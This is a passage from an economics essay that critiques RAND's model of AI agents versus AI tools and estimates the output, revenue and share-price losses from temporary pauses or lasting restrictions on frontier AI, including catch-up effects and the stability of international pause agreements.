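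The model may also understate how much AI tools help research. If AI made researchers 50 percent more productive from 2025 onwards, the equations as printed give output roughly 8 percent higher in 2045, instead of the reported 3 percent. The difference may come from the starting point, since the 0.9 percent growth in 2025 already includes any help AI gave researchers that year. But even an 8 percent gain would be only 3 percent of Agent World's average gain.

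### What the model assumes about agents

Agent World depends on perfect substitution. If a country has 100 workers and adds agents that can do the work of 900 more, its effective workforce grows tenfold. If agents can do only half of all tasks and people move to the other half, the effective workforce grows only 3.6-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use. No number of extra agents could then raise it above fourfold. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would be much lower if people and AI needed each other, and cites studies in which current AI complements workers.

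Agent World also assumes that AI safety is solved, meaning that agents do what people want, never cause a disaster and never have to be shut down. If there were a real chance of catastrophe, the expected gain would be smaller, and a slowdown might preserve output as well as lives.

The model also assumes that displaced workers immediately find other useful things to do and that companies need no time to reorganise. *GATE* (2025), which introduced Epoch AI's growth model, includes adjustment costs when an economy builds up capital and computing power quickly. Some economists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed to the decades-long lags of earlier technologies, and Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, suggests that AI may also take time to have its full effect. If Agent World grew at its median rate only from 2035, after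 ten years without any gain from AI, its economy in 2045 would be 31 percent larger than the one without AI, instead of 72 percent larger. A similar delay to tools would reduce their gain too, so the dollar loss from a frontier slowdown would shrink much more than the percentage lost.

Other assumptions also limit Agent World, most importantly the amount of computing an agent needs. Sytsma measures computing in petaFLOP-days, the work that a machine performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second does in a day. The report puts the human brain at the same speed and assumes that an agent works 5.7 hours a day, the average for a full-time US federal employee when weekends are included. On those assumptions, one petaFLOP-day would be enough for about four agents. In the simulations, an agent needs between 100 and 100,000 petaFLOP-days, and even the lowest figure is about 400 times the brain-based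 estimate. AI may well be much less efficient than the brain, but if it came close, there would be far more agents than in any of the simulations.

RAND's model also allows for little progress in AI software. Apart from the take-off effect, the number of agents per unit of computing never rises. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given AI capability falls about 13-fold a year, which suggests that the real number could rise much faster, at least for a while.

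The lowest assumed level of investment, 0.3 percent of GDP, is already out of date. It comes from comparing about $360 billion of yearly spending on cloud services with a world economy of about $100 trillion. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and one estimate for 2026 is $755 billion. The 2026 figure would be about 0.75 percent of the same world economy, though some of the money pays for land and buildings. However, the model has no explicit limit on electricity, and Sytsma cites a projection that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030. A power shortage could limit the number of agents however much companies wanted to invest.

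The research equation makes technology respond strongly to extra research. With φ at 0.45, a lasting 1 percent increase in research effort eventually improves technology by about 1.8 percent, compared with the usual estimate of about a third of a percent for the US economy. Sytsma describes a positive φ as making ideas harder to find, but an exponent of −0.45 would fit that description better. The response would then be about 0.7 percent, still above the usual estimate. A strong response helps Agent World most, because its research effort grows much faster.

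### Which assumptions matter most

To find out which assumptions affect the results most, Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the growth gap between the two worlds from the assumptions' values in each run. Sytsma then shuffled the values of one assumption at a time across the runs to measure how much the predictions depended on it. The number of agents per unit of computing mattered most. The share of GDP invested in computing and the research ability of each agent were also important.

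Agent World's advantage therefore comes largely from having so many workers. By 2045, the number of agents ranges from less than a tenth of the human workforce in some runs to thousands of times its size in others. The model holds agents' skill at ordinary work and research constant throughout each run.

If today's agents could already replace people at everything, an economy in a frontier slowdown could keep buying computers to run more of them and still get much of Agent World's growth. It would lose mainly the part of the take-off effect that depends on better models. If today's agents fall short, running more copies would not produce Agent World, because people would still have to do the remaining tasks. Sytsma accepts that one existing system may do less work than an average person, and six recent models also failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. A frontier slowdown would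 therefore leave the economy somewhere between the two worlds, and the 1 percent figure is not a good estimate of what it would keep.

The growth gap is also sensitive to φ, which describes how ideas build on one another. If φ changes by 0.01 as agents take over research, the gap moves by nearly 1 percentage point near the middle of the range and by up to 3 points near the ends. Nobody has the data to estimate this change, because agents have never done most of an economy's research.

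### The 90 percent threshold

In runs where agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. In runs where they make up at least 90 percent, Agent World's lead in annual growth is much larger by 2045. In different places, the report puts that lead at more than 15 percentage points, at least 25 and more than 30.

Sytsma attributes the threshold to the burden of knowledge, the idea that discoveries get harder as more is known. In the runs with at least 90 percent agents, TFP growth falls below its starting rate in the late 2030s. It recovers after 2042, once there are enough agents to overcome the added difficulty, and ends at 1.4 times its starting rate. If this is right, a policy that let agents do only half of all research would give up most of the benefit.

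The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the share of research done by agents is a result of each run, not something Sytsma set separately. Agents do most of the research when computing is plentiful and each unit of it runs many agents, and these conditions also produce huge numbers of agents for ordinary work. An economy where agents do 50 percent of the research therefore has a very different supply of labour from one where they do 90 percent. To isolate the effect of research, Sytsma would have to give both economies the same agents and then bar some of them from research.

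The productivity figures also suggest that research explains only part of the lead. If TFP growth started at the model's calibrated rate of 0.9 percent a year, 1.4 times that would be only about 1.3 percent. But according to the report, technology in these runs reaches four times its initial level by 2045, which would take average growth of about 7 percent a year. The two growth rates are hard to reconcile, and neither is large enough to explain a lead of 15 to 30 points. Most of the lead probably comes from the number of agents working throughout the economy.

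### What safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also asks how valuable Tool World's other advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output. For each world, Sytsma adds up output from 2025 to 2045, discounted at 8 percent a year, and then finds the guaranteed amount that a planner would consider as good as the uncertain outcomes in the simulations.

A planner who hardly minds uncertainty would need Tool World's other advantages to be worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP, while one who strongly dislikes it would need only 1.2 times. The cautious planner needs less because they give more weight to the runs in which agents add little. These are totals for the whole period, equal to about 12 to 29 percent of 2025 GDP a year when spread over 20 years at the same discount rate.

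Sytsma calls even the lower threshold relatively modest compared with the possibility of human extinction. At the $10 million per life that Charles Jones uses in his slides, a benefit of 1.2 to 2.8 times GDP per person is worth about as much as avoiding a 1 to 2.5 percent risk of death. On these numbers, someone who thinks agents would add a larger risk than that by 2045, and that a tools-only rule would remove it, should prefer Tool World. The model does not estimate the size of the risk.

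In a related calculation, bringing the take-off forward by one year is worth about 60 percent of 2025 GDP in the median run, or 5 percent per month. The estimates for one year range from 20 percent of GDP at the 5th percentile to 380 percent at the 95th. Using the monthly figure, Sytsma concludes that a safety measure that delayed the take-off by 24 months would use up the benefit, equal to 120 percent of 2025 GDP, that justifies Tool World for a cautious planner.

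The 60 percent figure probably overstates what a delay to AI would cost, because the formula moves the whole economy's growth forward by a year, including growth that would have happened without AI. By the same formula, an economy growing at 1.8 percent without AI would gain nearly 20 percent of GDP. The part that depends on AI is therefore closer to 40 percent in the median run, which would lengthen the 24 months to about three years.

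The study also considers only one economy, but a country that adopted a tools-only rule alone might lose ground to rivals. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing blocs and finds that an early lead sometimes fades and sometimes becomes self-reinforcing. Even without self-improving AI, a lead can last if the leader earns more from its agents and invests the money in more hardware. Like the earlier study, this model assumes perfect substitution and no alignment failures. Its results suggest that the break-even figures could be too low for a country acting alone, because they leave out any lasting loss of economic power.

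Stopping in 2045 also makes the break-even figures smaller. In many runs Agent World's lead is growing fastest then, and at an 8 percent discount rate, a dollar of output that year counts as only 21 cents. In a footnote, Sytsma lets the difference in growth continue after 2045 and finds that Tool World's other advantages would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP. The formula gives a finite answer only when the economy grows more slowly than the discount rate, so it doesn't work for the fastest runs. A longer horizon also raises the value of safety, because a catastrophe before 2045 would destroy everything people might have produced or enjoyed afterwards.

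## How the loss grows with the length of the slowdown

RAND's two scenarios differ for 20 years, but several proposals would restrict AI only temporarily. A government might impose a delay, stopping frontier training for two years and then letting developers resume at full speed, or a lasting restriction that keeps progress slower permanently. The two policies can look identical at first but lead to very different losses 20 years later.

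### Delays and lasting restrictions

After a delay of T years, AI contributes to output what it would have contributed T years earlier. If AI would have been adding g to annual growth, output falls short of the unrestricted path by

1 − e<sup>−gT</sup>.

| Extra growth from AI (g) | 1-year delay | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 points | 3% | 6% | 14% | 26% |
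| 15 points | 14% | 26% | 53% | 78% |
| 30 points | 26% | 45% | 78% | 95% |

The loss depends only on the product of g and T, so a two-year pause with g at 15 points causes the same loss as a ten-year pause with g at 3. The formula applies to a pause in which AI adds nothing new. The loss from a frontier pause would be smaller, because companies would keep adopting existing models.

At present g is small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds little effect of AI on aggregate productivity growth so far. Forecasts for the next decade or so differ widely. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. If growth without AI is 2 percent, a two-year delay would then reduce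 output by 4 to 6 percent. They also cite Dario Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent growth, which implies a loss of 14 to 21 percent. Another suggestion they cite, from an Anthropic researcher, they read as growth of 100 percent a year, which implies a loss of 74 percent.

A pause therefore reduces output only slightly while AI adds little to growth, but by a great deal once growth has accelerated. An early pause only postpones the larger loss. If progress resumes from where it stopped, a two-year pause in 2027 leaves the economy as far behind in 2045 as a two-year pause in 2035 would, and it also lowers output somewhat between 2027 and 2035. These losses add up over all later years, which is why RAND put such a high value on an earlier take-off.

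The case for pausing early depends on how much useful safety research the pause allows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares start dates for a pause in a scenario where AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A pause at the beginning reduces the danger most, because what safety researchers learn helps protect every later model. A pause that starts in about month 16 or later increases the danger, because the models already in use are dangerous by then. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half the early knowledge became outdated, the best start for a year-long pause would move to month 9. The scenario's main numbers, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not present them as estimates.

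The loss from a lasting restriction grows differently from the loss from a delay. Suppose unrestricted AI would add 15 percentage points to annual growth from now on. One policy delays this extra growth by two years, and another halves it permanently.

| Share of AI's gains kept | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year delay | 51% | 67% | 73% |
| Extra growth halved for good | 41% | 32% | 18% |

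After a two-year delay, the share of AI's economic growth that survives rises over time, because two years matter less as the total grows. Under a lasting restriction, that share keeps falling.

A pause meant to be temporary may last indefinitely. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides past moratoriums on technology into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. The first group includes the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which alters the abilities of viruses and other organisms. If a two-year pause on AI had a one-in-five chance of becoming the lasting restriction in the table, the expected share kept in year 20 would fall from 73 to 62 percent.

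### A two-year pause followed by slower progress

In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), Peter McCluskey, the investor and blogger who expects at least 30 percent growth by 2040, modelled a pause that combines both kinds of restriction. He says he did this because he was worried about his investments and wanted to predict how much political opposition a pause would face.

In his scenario, AI surprises markets and voters in 2027, and an international agency imposes drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028. The agency restricts data centres above a threshold that corresponds roughly to the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90 percent at first, and AI's capabilities improve a fifth as fast as they otherwise would. When training resumes in 2030, regulation holds progress to half its unrestricted speed. Without the pause, he assumes GDP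 growth would rise gradually to 30 percent by 2040, which he calls his guess at what markets will expect in 2028.

The share kept in the last row below comes from dividing his two revenue forecasts for the fast-growing part of the AI business.

| | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue without a pause | $1.5 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $32 trillion | $201 trillion |
| AI revenue with a pause | $0.9 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $7.4 trillion | $26 trillion |
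| Share kept | 60% | 43% | 23% | 13% |

The share falls after 2030 only because progress is slower after the pause. If revenue had grown at its unrestricted rate from the end of 2030, the share would have stayed at 43 percent and revenue in 2040 would have been $87 trillion. The two-year pause and its immediate aftermath therefore reduce 2040 revenue by a factor of 2.3, and the later regulation reduces it by a further factor of 3.4. The 13 percent share in 2040 reflects ten years of other rules as well as the pause.

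Revenue is only a rough measure of output. It leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and it can count the same money twice when one AI company buys from another. The share kept looks small because AI revenue grows so quickly on the unrestricted path, reaching about twice the size of today's world economy in 2040.

### Why a fall in share prices is not a fall in output

In McCluskey's main estimate, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, would drop 27.8 percent immediately and still be down 17.6 percent a year later.

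| Group of companies | Immediate fall | Fall after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 69% | 64% |
| Chip makers | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | 44% | 34% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| Rest of the index | 12% | 1% |

The length of the pause hardly affects the result. The index falls by 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one. The rules that follow the pause matter more. The index falls by 24.5 percent if they let AI progress at three-quarters of its unrestricted speed, and by 30.3 percent if they hold it to 30 percent of that speed. The result also depends on how central AI is to economic growth and on how much of AI's near-term value requires new frontier training runs. When McCluskey varies those two assumptions together, the fall ranges from 18.9 to 35.9 percent. The model also implies that the AI sector loses $840 trillion in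 market value, which is hard to believe because the four AI groups in the table are worth only $37 trillion before the pause.

A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it can fall steeply while output doesn't change. Suppose a company's profits grow by 6 percent a year and investors want a return of 10 percent. By the standard formula, its shares are worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.06) = 25 times next year's profit. If a pause lowers expected growth to 5 percent, they are worth only 20 times next year's profit. The price falls by a fifth, even though the company can make and sell as much next year as before.

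McCluskey expects interest rates of about 7 percent in 2029 with a pause and 11 percent without AI regulation, because unrestricted AI companies would borrow so heavily. Lower rates would help house builders and other businesses unrelated to AI. He also expects markets to overreact briefly, as nervous investors sell and others have to sell shares to repay loans secured by them. This part of the fall would reverse.

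Falling share prices reduce output somewhat, because people who feel poorer spend less. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that consumers spend 2.7 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. The immediate fall in share prices that McCluskey describes would wipe out $20 trillion, which at that rate would cut annual spending by $540 billion, or about 1.6 percent of today's US GDP. The effect would be smaller if foreigners owned some of the shares, and it would shrink as prices recovered.

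An older Goldman Sachs estimate, reported by Fortune (2025), measures sales instead of share prices. In the extreme case where the large cloud companies cut investment to its 2022 level, other companies would lose revenue equal to 30 percent of the $1 trillion in sales growth that the bank expected across the S&P 500, leaving growth of $700 billion. Cloud companies have roughly doubled their investment since that estimate, so returning to the 2022 level would now require a much larger cut.

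### Investment during a pause

A pause would probably lead AI companies to build fewer data centres if they had been building them in the hope of much stronger models. The immediate damage to the American economy would be modest, because most of the equipment is imported. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, examined this with the Federal Reserve's economic model. Data centres and their equipment cost about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Spending above the earlier trend is 1.3 percent of GDP, of which imports make up about 1 percentage point. By the third quarter of 2026, the building boom had raised GDP by 0.3 percent, or by 0.6 percent when combined with the rise in share prices.

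If both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which Furman says would be nothing like a recession. Econbrowser also expects growth to stay positive, but warns that a disorderly fall in the markets could make people too uncertain to spend. The research firm Capital Economics reaches a similar conclusion, provided demand for AI services stays firm, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Demand might well stay firm during a pause that left existing models on sale. Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the equipment, would suffer more than the United States.

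These estimates cover spending from the AI boom but not AI's effect on productivity. Over several years, the larger effect of lower investment would be a shortage of chips. Suppose the world's AI computing would otherwise double every six months, but investors lose interest and it doubles only once a year. After a two-year pause, computing would have grown fourfold instead of 16-fold, and companies could run only a quarter as many copies of the permitted models as they otherwise could. RAND's simulations suggest that the number of AI workers matters a great deal, so a pause that scared off investors could also hold back the AI it permitted.

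### Computing power freed from training

A pause would also free the chips that developers now use for training. In Gan's scenario, a developer uses half of its computing to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent to serve customers. If it used all of its computing to serve customers during a pause, they would get 2.2 times as much. Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of the computing behind it, so customers would be about 50 percent better off than they were with the same model before the pause. Real developers may divide their computing differently, but the gain would be large and almost immediate.

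Millidge hopes that much of the freed computing would go to biology and materials science. McCluskey expects regulators to have trouble telling harmless research from the kind they want to stop, so he assumes that a pause slows other high-performance computing by 15 percent. Both effects could occur. Millidge's outcome would be more likely under a rule that exempted whole fields by name, and McCluskey's under one that capped every large data centre.

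Developers might instead use the freed chips for safety research, as many supporters of a pause would prefer, and customers would have to wait. Gan considers a developer that puts all its computing into safety for a year and then follows its original plan a year late, with the usual small share for safety. Customers lose 51 percent of the value of AI services over the first two years but only 4.7 percent over five years, because services become so much more valuable later that the early loss is a small share of the total.

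### Catching up after the pause

Developers who resumed after a pause would have more chips than when they stopped, so they could move through the next stages faster than they would have without the pause. The economy would therefore end up behind by less than the length of the pause.

In Gan's scenario, quadrupling computing doubles the speed of research, and computing doubles every six months whatever the developer does. After stopping for a year, a developer could repeat its original progress with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and would progress faster if it kept using half. The equations give the delay to the last milestone for a pause at the start of the 18 months.

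| Length of pause | Computing doubles every six months | Doubles once a year during the pause | Does not grow during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 months late | 8 months late | 12 months late |
| 24 months | 13 months late | 17 months late | 24 months late |

If AI were adding 15 percentage points to annual growth, a two-year pause that caused only 13 months of delay would reduce output by about 15 percent, instead of the 26 percent lost with a full two-year delay.

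Catch-up depends on companies continuing to buy chips, so it can't happen in full if investment collapses. A government might also deliberately prevent catch-up to make the restart safer. After a two-year pause, the developer in the left-hand column completes the 18 months of progress in under seven months, which would give safety researchers that much less time to study each new model. After a five-year pause, the same equations give one month, which is hard to believe and would be alarming if true.

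### Countries outside the agreement

A country that paused alone would not stop the world's frontier for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a rival six months behind that would need about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The rival initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. With as much computing as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures also come from an illustrative scenario, and the 12 months is an input to it.

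Once the rival was ahead, the world economy would get much of the benefit of its stronger models. If businesses in the pausing country could buy those models, they would lose about a year of progress, and the country's own AI industry would lose sales. If the law banned foreign models too, the businesses' losses would keep growing for as long as the pause lasted.

If both countries joined a pause, each would lose more growth, and the pause might not last. Computing keeps growing while the frontier stands still, so a country that cheated in secret could reach the frontier in less time with each month that passes. In Gan's example, the time a cheating follower needs falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under six after two years. Each side therefore needs more and more monitoring to feel safe, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving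 the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 32 months, and doubling it makes any agreement impossible.

The five-year pause in Plan A would therefore need much better monitoring than the example assumes. If AI would have been adding 15 percentage points to growth, the loss from a full five-year pause would be 53 percent of output. If the pause broke down after 19 to 32 months, the loss would be roughly 21 to 33 percent, but the world would also miss the remaining years of caution.

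Some progress would continue even where governments enforced the pause. In an earlier forum comment, McCluskey guessed that a strict limit on computing would make AI progress only two to four times slower, because developers could still spread training over many sites and use their chips more efficiently. His later model assumes progress would be five times slower. If progress continues at half speed, a two-year pause causes a one-year delay. At a fifth of the usual speed, the delay is about 19 months.

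### Growth with AI halted at 2027 levels

McCluskey also predicted, in the discussion of Barnett's essay, that growth would pass 5 percent a year even if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027. He believes current AI has enough general intelligence to run robots that do a fair amount of manual work. Manufacturers still have to decide which robots to mass-produce, since robots made in small numbers cost too much. They also have to train the robots for particular jobs and perhaps wait for chips that use less energy.

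Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) answers the objection that robots are too clumsy by citing two research systems, ALOHA Unleashed and π0, in which better software seems to make up for limited hardware. In his pause model, robotics has about the same economic effect with or without a pause. A pause would slow some robot research, but robot makers would face less competition from AI developers for chips.

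He gives no calculation for the 5 percent, but the accounting formula used earlier offers a rough test. Jobs outside cognitive work employ 38 percent of American workers. If robots did a tenth of that work by 2030, as McCluskey also predicted, and halved its cost, TFP would rise by

0.60 × 0.38 × 0.10 × 0.69 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percent.

In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, GDP rises about two and a half times as much as TFP, so robots would add about 4 percent to GDP. That is one point a year for four years, which would bring growth to about 3 percent. For growth to be 5 percent a year for a decade, robots would have to do about half of all manual work by the end of the decade, and companies would have to use existing AI models on nearly every task the models suit. That is possible if McCluskey is right about the engineering, but adoption would have to be far faster than it has been for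 driverless cars.

Even growth of 5 percent would preserve only a small part of the gains McCluskey expects from unrestricted AI. Suppose that without restrictions, growth rises steadily from 2 percent in 2027 to 30 percent in 2040. Under a permanent halt, growth rises to 5 percent and stays there. Under a two-year delay, it also rises to 5 percent during the pause, then follows the unrestricted path two years late.

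| Share of AI's gains kept | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent halt, growth of 5 percent | 62% | 22% | 8% |
| Two-year delay, then full speed | 62% | 57% | 56% |

Compared with an economy without AI, the economy in 2040 would still be nearly 50% larger with the permanent halt and more than four times as large with the two-year delay.
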